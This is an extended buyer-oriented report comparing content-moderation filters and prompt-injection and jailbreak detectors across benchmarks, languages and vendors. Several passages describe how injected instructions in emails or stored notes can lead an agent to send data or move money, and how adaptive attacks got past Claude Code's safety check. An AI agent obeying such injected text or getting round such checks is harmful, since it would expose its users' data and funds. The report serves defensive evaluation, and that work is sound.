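Amazon's service did very well on Civil Comments, but it wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless posts in HateXplain and missed half of the hate in ToxiGen. A buyer who saw only one of these results would badly misjudge the service. The other four of the five services caught far less of the implicit hate in SBIC and ToxiGen than of the explicit hate in HateXplain. Amazon's service showed the same gap on ToxiGen.

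On three of the datasets, Google's service caught the most hate but also flagged half or more of the harmless messages. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Google may have chosen caution because it assumed human moderators would check the flags. Google warns customers in its documentation that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy". A chatbot filter usually blocks messages without human review, so a 50% false positive rate would make it unusable.

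Some of the other poor results may be due to the threshold for flagging a message. The researchers also calculated AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. Perspective flagged only a quarter of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, but its AUC was 83%, so a customer could have caught more of them by lowering the threshold. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 52%, so no threshold would separate hateful messages from harmless ones well.

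Perspective's results also show how much better a product can score on its seller's own data than on other data. Jigsaw reported an AUC of 97% to 99% on its held-out test set. In the audit, Perspective scored 97% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, and between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets.

### How one word changes the score

Hartmann and colleagues call the wrongful flagging of legitimate speech over-moderation and the failure to flag hate under-moderation. To find out why the services over-moderate, they replaced the name of a marginalised group in a sentence with the name of a dominant one, for example "Latino" with "white", and compared the scores. Because they changed nothing else, any difference in score came from the group's name.

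They built 34 such word pairs and applied them to 25,738 pairs of simple template sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with words in the "gay" group scored on average 0.24 higher than those with the dominant counterpart. If a harmless sentence about a straight couple scored 0.30 and the threshold were 0.50, an increase of 0.24 would bring the same sentence about a gay couple to 0.54, and the service would flag it.

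Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores of all five services. Overall, identity words had the strongest effect on Amazon's service, mainly those for Muslim and Jewish people, and the weakest on OpenAI's. Words for Asian and Latin American people had little effect, and in most samples the Latin American terms scored lower than "white". The differences were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, because hateful sentences already score close to the maximum.

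The cause is probably the data used to train such classifiers. In the HateXplain dataset, 85% of the sentences containing the test's neutral group names were labeled as hate. A classifier trained on similar data can learn that the word "gay" predicts hate and then wrongly flag a sentence that simply mentions a gay person.

The same reliance on particular words also leads to under-moderation. The researchers masked words in misclassified sentences to estimate how much each contributed to the score. Group names raised the scores of harmless sentences, while pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful ones. Hate speech that doesn't name a group, or refers to it by an unfamiliar paraphrase, lacks the word the classifier relies on.

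Two of the researchers then read 928 of the false positives and 1,086 of the misses. In 27% of the false positives from Microsoft's service, the name of a group triggered the flag in an otherwise neutral sentence. Descriptive statements made up 35% of the false positives from Google's. Other false positives were counter-speech, in which someone answers or condemns hate, and slurs that members of a group use about themselves. A government department would see similar text whenever a citizen quoted an insult in a discrimination complaint.

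For 19% to 30% of the misses, depending on the service, the reviewers either thought the text wasn't hateful or were unsure how to classify it. A gap of a few points between two services' headline figures could therefore come from how the texts were labeled.

### Which groups get the worst service

Hartmann and colleagues found that the services missed hate against disabled people most consistently and also tended to miss hate against Asian and Latin American people. The researchers think examples of such hate are scarce in the training data. Over-moderation mainly affected text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people.

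The most extreme case was Google's service on ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of the 400 sentences, although only half were hateful. It therefore caught nearly all the hateful sentences, but also wrongly flagged at least 185 of the other 200.

A service's performance for one group can vary between datasets. For LGBTQIA+ people, OpenAI's service had a group-level AUC of 72% on Civil Comments, 86% on ToxiGen and 95% on HateXplain. A buyer therefore can't expect this audit's ranking of groups to hold in their own traffic. The word-swap test carries over better, because a bank can run it on its own customers' sentences. The test requires pairs of sentences that should be treated the same, but they don't need to be labelled for hate.

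### Four products in eight languages

*Lost in Moderation* covers only hate speech in English. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested products that a buyer of AI guardrails is more likely to consider: Azure AI Content Safety, Google's Model Armor, OpenAI Moderation and Lakera Guard. It tested them in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese.

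The researchers come from AI Singapore (a national research programme), the Thai university VISTEC and Google. The test isn't strictly independent, because Google sells Model Armor, one of the four products tested. There is no sign that Google's involvement helped Model Armor, which came last of the four on the benchmark's main measure for general prompts.

The benchmark has three parts:

- General prompts. The researchers took 600 prompts from English safety datasets, and annotators corrected machine translations of them until they read naturally. In each language 349 are harmful and 251 are safe.
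- Prompts on local subjects. Native speakers wrote safe and harmful prompts in equal numbers about festivals, landmarks, public figures and similar topics.
- Requests to write something that goes against local customs, such as an article encouraging people to break a religious taboo.

The general prompts allow the cleanest comparison between languages because every language has the same 600 items. The detection rates below are calculated from the paper's F1 scores, its false positive rates and the number of harmful prompts. As before, the detection rate is given first.

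| Product | English | Indonesian | Thai | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 42% / 7% | 31% / 5% | 23% / 6% | 27% / 6% | 12% / 6% |
| Google Model Armor | 50% / 16% | 41% / 15% | 48% / 19% | 38% / 18% | 25% / 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54% / 5% | 40% / 4% | 36% / 5% | 12% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Lakera Guard | 70% / 12% | 64% / 4% | 54% / 3% | 59% / 10% | 63% / 17% |

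Even in English, three of the four products caught about half of the harmful prompts or fewer. They probably missed some because they have no category for that type of harm. Azure's four text categories, for example, don't include fraud, defamation or false election information, which the benchmark's guidelines count as harmful. A bank that cares about fraud would want to know about this gap before buying.

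Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate in all five columns, but its false positive rate varied from 3% in Thai to 23% in Vietnamese. A Vietnamese-speaking customer would therefore be wrongly blocked far more often than a Thai-speaking one.

Meta's downloadable 8-billion-parameter model, LlamaGuard-3, averaged an F1 of 78.6% and a false positive rate of 12% across the eight languages, compared with 72.3% and 11% for Lakera Guard. On this benchmark, a buyer with the staff to run an open model would have done at least as well by F1 with LlamaGuard-3 as with Lakera Guard.

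### Turning severity levels into one score

The paper's main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), gives a different ranking. To calculate it, a tester plots precision against detection rate at every possible threshold and measures the area under the resulting curve. On the general prompts in English, OpenAI comes first with 88.0, followed by Lakera with 82.4, Azure with 80.0 and Model Armor with 79.1.

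AUPRC needs a number for every message, and the products don't all supply one. Tasawong and colleagues converted their outputs as follows:

- OpenAI already gives a continuous score between 0 and 1.
- Azure gives a whole number from 0 to 7, which they spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- Model Armor gives a whole number from 0 to 3, which became 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1.
- Lakera gives one of five verbal levels, from "unlikely" to "confident", which became 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1.

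AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so their exact values don't affect it, but the number of levels on the scale does. Suppose a harmful message deserves a score of 0.62 and a harmless one 0.58. With a continuous score, a threshold between the two blocks the harmful message and allows the harmless one. On a four-level scale, both messages get the same score, so every threshold treats them alike. OpenAI's finer scale therefore gives it an advantage on this measure.

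The advantage matters to a customer who is willing to tune the threshold. OpenAI's high AUPRC and middling F1 suggest that its scores separate harmful from harmless prompts well, but that the threshold used to calculate F1 was too high. The researchers found the same with two downloadable models, whose F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 rather than the usual 0.5. The detection and false positive rates are more informative for a customer who plans to use a product as supplied.

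AUPRC also has to be compared with the score from random guessing, which equals the share of harmful items in the test, or 58% for the general prompts. OpenAI's AUPRC in Burmese was 58.3, no better than chance, which is consistent with its detection rate of zero.

The share of harmful items also makes the results on local customs harder to interpret. In English, the tested systems' average AUPRC was about 36 points lower on requests to break a custom than on the general prompts. The researchers attribute the fall to poor cultural understanding, but only 22% of the requests to break a custom count as harmful, so a product that guessed at random would also have fallen by 36 points, from 58 to 22. Better evidence for a cultural weakness is that OpenAI's service flagged very few of these requests in English, harmful or otherwise, with an average F1 of 15% and a false positive rate below 1%.

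The labels for this part are also less certain. Annotators could call an item safe, sensitive or harmful, and they often disagreed, for example about criticism of Thailand's royal family. The researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive answers as harmful. Model Armor, the only commercial product they tested on answers, flagged almost none of those counted as harmful in this part. About 85% of those answers had only a "sensitive" label, so another organisation might not have counted them as harmful.

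### A government benchmark in Singapore

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, helped build RabakBench, a benchmark based on how people in Singapore write. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Lost in Localization*. It has 1,341 messages in Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, and translations of each into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The harms it covers are hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct.

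The researchers collected Singlish comments from local web forums and rewrote some of them as requests to a chatbot. Three language models then labelled every message by majority vote. The researchers had chosen these models because their labels agreed well with those of six Singlish-speaking experts on a trial set of 50 messages. Another language model produced the translations, guided by examples from professional linguists.

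They tested 13 systems on default settings, using a threshold of 0.5 where a system returned a probability. The five commercial services had these average F1 scores across the four languages:

| Service | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | 69.5% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 51.1% |
| Perspective API | 28.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 21.5% |

Because 76.6% of the messages are harmful, a product that flagged every message would have an F1 of about 87%, higher than any of the 13 systems achieved. The paper's main results don't include false positive rates, which would reveal that such a product also flagged every harmless message.

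The gap between first and second place is also smaller than it looks. About 22% of the Singlish messages came from an automated process that searched for mistakes by five filters, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's Model Armor wasn't one of the five, so none of the messages were designed to fool it. The labels add some noise, and with 1,341 messages per language, chance alone can move an F1 score by two or three points.

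None of this can explain a result as extreme as Amazon's. Its F1 was 66.5% in Singlish, 18.5% in Malay, and 0.6% in both Chinese and Tamil. At 0.6%, the product caught about three of the roughly 1,030 harmful messages, which suggests that the tested configuration didn't cover Chinese or Tamil at all. A buyer should ask AWS which languages the chosen configuration supports and test the answer with a few obviously harmful messages in each.

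Two downloadable models scored highest, Qwen3Guard with 82.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard with 81.7%, but the test setup favoured both. The researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the benchmark's own definitions of harm as its policy. They ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which is an advantage when three-quarters of the messages are harmful. The gpt-oss-safeguard result is still encouraging for buyers, because an organisation can give that model its own rules in the same way.

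The benchmark also shows why a government can't simply borrow another organisation's definition of harm. Singlish speakers may talk about jumping onto the railway tracks to express frustration, and Chua and colleagues report that most of the filters treated the phrase as a serious risk of self-harm. A retailer would call that a false positive, but a hospital might want someone to check. The benchmark's category of sexual content unsuitable for minors includes a sentence about how condoms work. A public health service would want its chatbot to explain this, so the best filter for the service could score badly in that category.

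Filters built for local languages can also be inaccurate. Several of the same researchers developed LionGuard 2, a moderation model for Singapore. When Tasawong and colleagues tested it on their general prompts, it wrongly flagged 45% of the harmless ones in Malay and 38% in Tamil.

### Filters for humanitarian work

Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source tools for building and connecting guardrails, has tested custom rules in English and Farsi. The company has an interest in the subject, so the work isn't strictly independent, and it did not test the commercial services above. The tests are still relevant because many buyers will write their own rules and then translate them.

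Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) contains 655 rated answers from three language models to questions about migration and asylum, in English paired with Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish or Pashto. Native speakers found recurring faults, such as unsafe referrals and missing disclaimers, which the project team then turned into rules for a guardrail.

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai's account of the test, reports that the guardrails scored English and Farsi answers differently under identical policies. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, adds that the scores also differed depending on whether the same policy was written in English or Farsi. A hospital that translates its policy for each patient group would therefore need to test every combination of policy language and message language it plans to use.

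Many of the rules also depended on information that a filter can't get from the text alone, such as whether an aid organisation exists. Mozilla.ai then gave the guardrails access to tools such as web search and let 35 conference participants compare them with versions without them. The two versions reached the same verdict 90% of the time. This was a demonstration rather than a controlled test, and the agreement doesn't show that either version was right.

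### What an English score tells other users

A product's English score is a poor guide to its performance in another language, and no fixed adjustment works because the drop varies by product. From English to Tamil, Lakera Guard's detection rate on the general prompts fell by about a sixth, while OpenAI's fell by more than three-quarters. The ranking of products can also change. OpenAI caught more than Azure in English, but less than half as much as Azure in Tamil.

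A failure in another language can also be hard to notice. OpenAI's false positive rate fell along with its detection rate, to 1% in Tamil and zero in Burmese. A bank that judged its filter by customers' complaints would conclude that it worked especially well for Burmese speakers, even though it was blocking nothing. The bank could detect the problem by comparing the share of messages blocked in each language, if it logs each message's language.

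Translating messages into English before filtering them can hide harmful content from the filter. Chua and colleagues found that most standard translation models either toned down abusive text, because of their own safety filters, or mistranslated local slang. A buyer who wants to use translation should test the translation and filtering together, using original messages from users.

Dialect and mixed language need separate tests. The paper that introduced WildGuard, a downloadable model, reports an average F1 of 86.1% on standard English benchmarks. On RabakBench, WildGuard scored 78.9% in Singlish and 2.3% in Tamil. A local authority whose residents mix languages within a sentence can't assume that these scores apply to their messages.

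### Results for products that have changed

Perspective API's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so any organisation that still relies on it has less than a month to switch. Jigsaw says it won't offer direct help with migration.

The closure also affects evidence about other products. Researchers have often used Perspective's scores as a stand-in for human judgement when measuring how toxic a language model's output is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines what losing the service means for evaluation. If a seller claims to have cut toxic output by some percentage as measured by Perspective, nobody will be able to repeat that measurement in 2027, so a buyer should ask for a new one that uses human labels.

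The Microsoft, Google and Amazon products in the 2024 audit were Azure Content Moderator, the Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend. The companies' current guardrail products are Azure AI Content Safety, Model Armor and Bedrock Guardrails, which the audit didn't test. Google's 77% false positive rate on HateXplain is therefore not evidence against Model Armor. OpenAI's service kept its name, but both South-East Asian benchmarks cite a new moderation model that OpenAI announced in 2024, so their results are probably for a different model from the one in the audit.

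The South-East Asian results are more recent, but they too come from 2025 versions, including Lakera Guard under its old name. A seller who says a newer version has fixed the language gap may be right. The seller can test that version on RabakBench and SEA-SafeguardBench, which are at least partly public, and show the results for each language, with false positive rates. As with any public benchmark, the buyer should then confirm the claim on private messages.

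The faults have lasted longer than any one version. Researchers had documented the reliance on group names in freely available classifiers before Hartmann and colleagues found it in all five commercial services. Both South-East Asian benchmarks showed weak detection in Tamil, although they used different messages and labelling methods. A buyer can't use these studies to pick a product in December 2026, but can use them to choose which messages to test first: neutral sentences that name a group, insults without slurs, and ordinary harmful requests in every language the organisation serves.

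## How well products stop prompt attacks

Detectors for prompt attacks are harder to evaluate than filters for harmful content, because attackers adapt to them. An attacker whose message is blocked can try a different one, so a product may catch every attack in a test and still miss a new one.

An attack can also consist of ordinary words. The sentence "please send a copy of this statement to the address below" is harmless in an email between colleagues. But if a bank's AI agent reads that email to summarise it and sends the statement, the same sentence has worked as an indirect prompt injection. Whether the sentence is an attack depends on who wrote it and whether the agent should take orders from that person, and a detector that receives only the text cannot reliably determine either.

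### Seven products on new attacks

Palit and Woods (2025), of the University of Edinburgh, searched the market in August 2024 and found 13 products that filter what goes into or comes out of a model. In *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, they tested all four open-source products but only three of the nine commercial ones, because the other sellers didn't take part.

The researchers assembled 500 messages, 379 of them attacks, aimed at four imaginary applications, including a personal-finance chatbot with access to customers' bank details. About a quarter of the 121 harmless messages deliberately resembled attacks. The researchers tested the products on each message alone, then again with the application's instructions in front of it. They also tested the products on a public collection of 263 attacks and 399 harmless messages from the company deepset.

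The table gives the results for six of the products, with the detection rate first and the false positive rate second.

| Product | New attacks, message alone | New attacks, with the application's instructions | Public deepset collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50% / 6% | 71% / 14% | 71% / 1% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36% / 7% | 48% / 7% | 39% / 0% |
| CalypsoAI Moderator | 30% / 8% | 32% / 10% | 44% / 7% |
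| LLM Guard (open source) | 60% / 12% | 56% / 36% | 41% / 1% |
| Vigil (open source) | 52% / 9% | 42% / 4% | 45% / 1% |
| Rebuff (open source) | 84% / 68% | timed out | 76% / 29% |

The three commercial products missed at least half of the new attacks when they were given only the message. Rebuff caught far more, but only by also blocking two-thirds of the harmless messages.

When given the application's instructions, Lakera Guard caught 71% of the attacks instead of 50%, but its false positive rate more than doubled. LLM Guard caught slightly fewer attacks with the instructions than without them, and wrongly blocked three times as many harmless messages. A buyer should therefore find out whether the product will receive those instructions in daily use, and test it the same way.

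The source of the attacks mattered even more. When given only the message, Lakera Guard missed 22% of the attacks generated by one automated tool and 86% of those generated by another. The groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a tester using only one of the tools would have reached a very different verdict depending on which one it was.

CalypsoAI's product is now F5 AI Guardrails, which scored 98% in the test F5 commissioned. The Edinburgh result of 30% is for an older version and different attacks, so it doesn't disprove F5's figure, but it is a good reason to ask F5 what has changed since and to run the current version on attacks F5 hasn't seen.

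### A larger test in 2026

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers and tested 19 of them on prompt attacks. The test is independent, since none of the researchers works for a guardrail seller and the UK government's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. The test includes specialist detectors and general-purpose language models that the researchers instructed to act as filters.

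They reported results for prompt injection and jailbreaks separately. The prompt-injection test used the deepset collection and a second public one, with 462 attacks and 1,766 harmless messages in total. The jailbreak test used four collections, two of which the researchers built, with about 17,000 attacks and 1,945 harmless requests. Each rate below is an average over the collections, again with the detection rate first.

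| System | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 96% / 14% | 95% / 82% |
| PIGuard (downloadable) | 92% / under 1% | 73% / 59% |
| LLM Guard (open source) | 63% / 1% | 63% / 50% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 58% / under 1% | 52% / 31% |
| GPT-5.2 as a filter | 66% / 2% | 91% / 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b as a filter | 69% / 3% | 88% / 15% |

Lakera Guard caught slightly more prompt injections than PIGuard, a detector that anyone can download, but it also blocked far more harmless inputs. At these rates, Lakera Guard would wrongly block about 1,440 of every 10,000 harmless documents, and PIGuard about 30. The general-purpose models did worse than both, but the researchers had told them to look for harmful content rather than injections, and a better instruction might have narrowed the gap.

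Lakera Guard's false positive rate of 82% on jailbreaks comes from innocent requests worded like jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often the product would block ordinary traffic. Waibl and colleagues label these requests harmless because they judge the intention, not the form. A bank might decide that its customers have no reason to write like that and prefer to block such messages, in which case many of the "false positives" would be correct.

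Nearly half of these harmless items are also variations on a single sentence, so they amount to far fewer than 1,945 separate tests. The same project's test of content filters gives a figure more relevant to most buyers. In that test, Lakera Guard blocked 20% of 300 plainly harmless requests.

All of these figures are for Lakera's default policy, which customers can change. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), the paper behind Gate AI's comparison, notes that Lakera advertises a false positive rate as low as 0.1% to 0.2%. Lakera measured that rate on its own benchmark, after adjusting the product to each customer. A buyer who wants the advertised rate should ask for that adjustment during the trial, then measure the detection rate again.

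Neither Palit and Woods nor Waibl and colleagues tested the prompt-attack filters of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails or Google's Model Armor. The competitor-run comparisons described earlier cover them, but a buyer considering either product will learn more from running their own test.

### The same product with different scores

Both studies ran Lakera Guard on the same 662 deepset messages. It caught 71% of the attacks in the Edinburgh test and 92% in the 2026 test, but the share of harmless messages it wrongly blocked rose from under 1% to 16%. LLM Guard's results were almost the same both times, which suggests that the two teams used the data similarly. The most likely explanation is that Lakera Guard, or its default policy, had become stricter. A buyer who relied on the older result would expect it to wrongly block about three of the 399 harmless messages, but in the newer test it blocked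 about 64.

LLM Guard's scores vary just as much when the messages change. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compared it with Vigil and Rebuff, and it caught every attack but had the most false positives of the three. In the Edinburgh test, it caught 60% of the new attacks. The two tests' results for Rebuff differ even more. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* recommends Rebuff for most uses because it had so few false positives, but in the Edinburgh test it blocked 68% of the harmless messages.

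Tests of the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard show a similar gap between the developer's results and outside ones. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta reported that the detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 3.9%, and 71.4% of indirect injections with a false positive rate of 1%. *PromptShield* (2025), by researchers who had built their own detector, reported that Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 3%. The two tests used different messages, so both results may be accurate.

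Results for Prompt Guard 2, the next version, varied as much within a single study. In the 2026 test, it caught 94% of the attacks in one public collection and 23% of those in the other, so its average of 58% is far from its result on either.

Goehausen and Sousa also list other people's measurements of Lakera Guard. The developers of GenTel-Shield, a rival detector, measured F1 scores from 69% to 96% across three types of attack, which are listed without false positive rates. The developer of another rival measured an F1 score of 81% with a false positive rate of 29.5%. These scores are weak evidence of how good Lakera Guard is, but they are consistent with the academic results in that no single number describes it.

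### Why published attack lists overstate protection

The deepset collection has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their detectors on it. Goehausen and Sousa think that public collections like it are almost certainly in the training data of any detector built on a modern language model, including their own company's. Their claim is more believable because it casts doubt on their company's own results.

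Palit and Woods suspected the same when the products did better on the deepset messages than on theirs. Their evidence is less clear than it appears, because the improvement is in accuracy, which depends on the mix of harmful and harmless messages. A product that blocked nothing would score 24% on their collection and 60% on deepset's, which has a larger share of harmless messages. Azure Prompt Shield's accuracy rose from 50% to 77%, but its detection rate rose only from 36% to 39%, and LLM Guard's detection rate fell.

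Lakera Guard's results support the researchers' suspicion more strongly, since it caught more attacks on the deepset collection and also made fewer mistakes with harmless messages. But the researchers acknowledge that the deepset attacks may simply be easier to catch.

A test can also favor a product if a related model wrote some of the test messages. In an early run of Waibl and colleagues' test of content filters, a small model from the French company Mistral scored 97%, well ahead of everything else. Another Mistral model had written some of the test messages. After the researchers had an unrelated model reword those messages, the score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely moved. A buyer who generates test attacks with a language model should therefore avoid one from the same family as the product.

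Sellers can check for some of this themselves. Gate AI trained its detector repeatedly, each time leaving out one public collection of messages and testing on that collection. The result was far below the average on one collection, whose messages are unlike the others. This check can't exclude text that the underlying language model read before Gate AI began its own training, but it is more informative than a score on familiar data. A buyer can ask any seller for the same test.

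A fixed list of attacks also doesn't adapt to the product being tested, and adding new material doesn't fix this. Adaptive testing has produced much higher bypass rates than fixed lists. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a test Anthropic commissioned of the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its coding agent, recorded no successful attacks in 72 scenarios run ten times each, while an outside researcher succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample of attempts.

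Fixed lists of attacks are still useful for rejecting products and comparing versions. A detector that misses well-known attacks is unlikely to stop an adversary who is trying to get past it, and a drop in its score after an update is a clear warning. But a high score doesn't show that the product will stop 98% of the attacks a bank receives, because nobody knows what those attacks will be.

### Security, efficiency and utility

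A buyer also has to weigh protection against what it costs. Wang and colleagues propose a framework with three parts:

- Security is measured by the Pass Guardrail Rate, for the filter alone, and the Attack Success Rate, for the filter and the model together.
- Efficiency is the extra delay and the extra memory that the guardrail needs on the graphics processors that run it.
- Utility is the false positive rate.

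The study applied the method to 13 guardrail configurations, testing each against nine kinds of jailbreak. The guardrails were academic or downloadable systems, not commercial cloud services, so the study is more useful for its method than as a guide to what to buy.

No configuration was best on every measure. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, let the fewest attacks succeed when it checked incoming messages. But it was also among the slowest and needed the most memory. SelfDefend, which looks for harmful passages in a request, added almost no delay. However, one version of it wrongly blocked 22% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. WildGuard wrongly blocked more than 10% of that set when it checked the request alone, and less than 5% when it also checked the model's answer.

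The researchers then scaled all five measures from 0 to 1 and averaged them. Meta's Prompt Guard came first because it is small and fast, despite treating 60% of the attacks as safe. GuardReasoner's check on incoming messages came last, even though it let the fewest attacks succeed.

That ranking depends on giving memory use as much weight as protection. A hospital that rents its filter as a cloud service doesn't have to provide the memory, and it might accept a second's delay. Averaging only the three scores for security and utility moves the version of GuardReasoner that checks answers from 11th place to first, and Prompt Guard from first to seventh. A buyer can reweight any published ranking that gives the separate scores, and has reason to be wary of one that doesn't.

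The researchers also tried five guardrails on 203 prompt injections from the deepset collection. The guardrails, all designed to catch jailbreaks or harmful content, let through 51% to 91% of the injections.

### The reply that a filter is one layer among several

A seller can fairly reply that nobody should rely on a filter alone. The model is also trained to refuse harmful requests, the application can limit the model's actions, and staff can approve important ones. A filter that misses 30% of attacks may still be worth buying if the other layers stop most of what it misses.

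The evidence for that reply has to come from tests of the whole system, such as those by Wang and colleagues. With no guardrail, 23.7% of the attacks succeeded against Llama 3, a small model from Meta. With a guardrail, between 13.5% and 30.3% succeeded, depending on the guardrail. Two of the 13 configurations left the system no safer. The worst result came from a method that alters the user's message instead of blocking it.

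How much a guardrail helps depends on the model it protects. Without a guardrail, 64.9% of the attacks succeeded against Vicuna, an older model that refuses less often. GuardReasoner's check on incoming messages cut that to 15.6%, a drop of 49 percentage points, but it cut Llama 3's rate by only ten points. A seller who demonstrates a guardrail on a weak model will show a much larger improvement than a customer with a stronger model can expect.

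Layers also protect less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates. GuardReasoner's check missed 28.0% of the attacks, and 23.7% succeeded against Llama 3 alone. If the two failures were independent, 28.0% × 23.7%, or about 6.6%, of attacks would get past both. The measured rate was 13.5%, about twice as high, mainly because of one kind of attack that is spread over several messages. It succeeded 91% of the time against Llama 3 alone, and GuardReasoner classified 96% of such attacks as safe. A seller who multiplies the failure rates of several layers should have to show that the layers fail on different attacks.

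Refusal training may not help at all against a prompt injection with harmless wording. Models learn to refuse requests for weapons or abuse, but a request to forward a bank statement isn't harmful in itself. The remaining defenses against such an attack are limits on the agent's actions and approval by staff, and the customer has to set up both. A seller who counts them as part of the protection should say so in the quote and include a test result for a system that has them.

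### What a text filter cannot see when an agent acts

The detection rates above are all for pieces of text. Waibl and colleagues didn't test agents, conversations with several messages, or real traffic. Their prompt injection result is the share of malicious messages that a detector flagged, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would do something it shouldn't.

Goehausen and Sousa give the example of an assistant that can read a user's email and send replies. A single line in an incoming message could lead the assistant to send mail for the attacker or disclose earlier correspondence. The resulting email might be polite and contain no forbidden words. To recognise the problem, a control would need information that isn't in the text: who asked for the email, whether the recipient should have its contents, and whether sending it was part of the user's request.

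Heaton notes that in the successful attacks on Claude Code, each of the agent's decisions was defensible and the failure came from the sequence. A filter that judges one message or tool call at a time can therefore approve every step of such an attack. Model Armor, for example, keeps no history, so it cannot examine the sequence.

An instruction can also take effect long after the filter has checked it. Some agents store notes or documents for later use, so a malicious line saved on Monday might influence an unrelated request on Friday. Gate AI's tests don't cover these delayed attacks, because they score each message separately, and they also leave out attacks in images and speech. The public collections contain few legal contracts, clinical notes or financial filings, which are the documents an agent in a bank or hospital would mostly read.

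The damage a missed attack can cause depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails a month, ten of them contain an attack, and the detector catches 92% of the attacks. On average, about one attack a month gets through. If the agent can only write summaries for staff, the attack will probably produce a misleading summary. If it can also send email and move money, one missed attack could cause a reportable breach.

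The buyer should list what each agent can read and change before comparing detectors. Removing a permission the agent doesn't need stops attackers from using it, even if detectors miss the attack, and blocks no legitimate messages. For the remaining permissions, the system should check each action against rules outside the model, such as a list of approved recipients or a payment limit, and ask a person to confirm serious actions. Tests should count the unauthorised actions the agent completes as well as the messages its filter flags.

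## How often legitimate requests are blocked

Attacks are rare in most organisations' traffic, so a product with a low false positive rate can still block far more legitimate messages than attacks. Suppose a bank's chatbot receives a million messages a month and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are attacks. A product with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% would block 900 attacks and 19,980 legitimate messages, so only about 4% of the messages it blocked would be attacks.

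The next table repeats the sum with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

| | 2% false positive rate | 0.2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked (of 1,000) | 900 | 900 |
| Legitimate messages blocked (of 999,000) | 19,980 | 1,998 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 4% | 31% |
| Time to review every block, at three minutes each | 1,044 hours | 145 hours |

If the guardrail blocked 2% of legitimate messages, the bank would need about seven full-time staff to review the blocks, and they would find one attack in every 23 blocked messages. People who see that many false alarms may start to release messages without reading them. At 0.2%, one person could review the blocks, and nearly a third of them would be real attacks.

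The higher rate would wrongly block about 670 customer messages a day, compared with 67 at the lower rate. If the errors were spread evenly, a customer who sends ten messages a month would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong block at the higher rate and a 2% chance at the lower one.

Better detection hardly changes the result. If the product caught every attack but still had a false positive rate of 2%, only 5% of the requests it blocked would be attacks. At a detection rate of 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the blocked requests to be attacks.

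The base rate, meaning the share of messages that are attacks, matters just as much. If it were 1%, only 31% of blocks would be correct even at a false positive rate of 2%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, includes the same calculation for two trained detectors. When the base rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, one detector's precision (the share of its blocks that were correct) fell from 89% to 7%, and the other's fell from 81% to 4%. A seller who quotes precision should therefore also state the share of attacks in the test.

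Many sellers don't publish their false positive rate, which a buyer needs for this calculation. When Goehausen and Sousa collected published results for rival detectors, they found this rate less often than any other measure.

### Three cloud platforms at their strictest settings

Unit 42's 2025 study *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells a rival product and so benefits if buyers think the built-in filters are inadequate.

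The researchers used 1,000 harmless prompts, including general-knowledge questions, maths problems, requests to review code and requests about images. Some contained words that look alarming out of context, such as "kill switch". The 123 attacks came from a public collection of jailbreaks, and each had already worked on at least one model. The researchers switched on every safety filter at its strictest setting and used the same language model on all three platforms.

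The table shows the results for the input filters. The last two columns apply each platform's rates to the bank's million messages.

| | Attacks blocked (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Legitimate messages blocked per month | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) | 999 | 35% |
| Platform 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) | 5,994 | 13% |
| Platform 3 | 114 (93%) | 131 (13.1%) | 130,869 | 0.7% |

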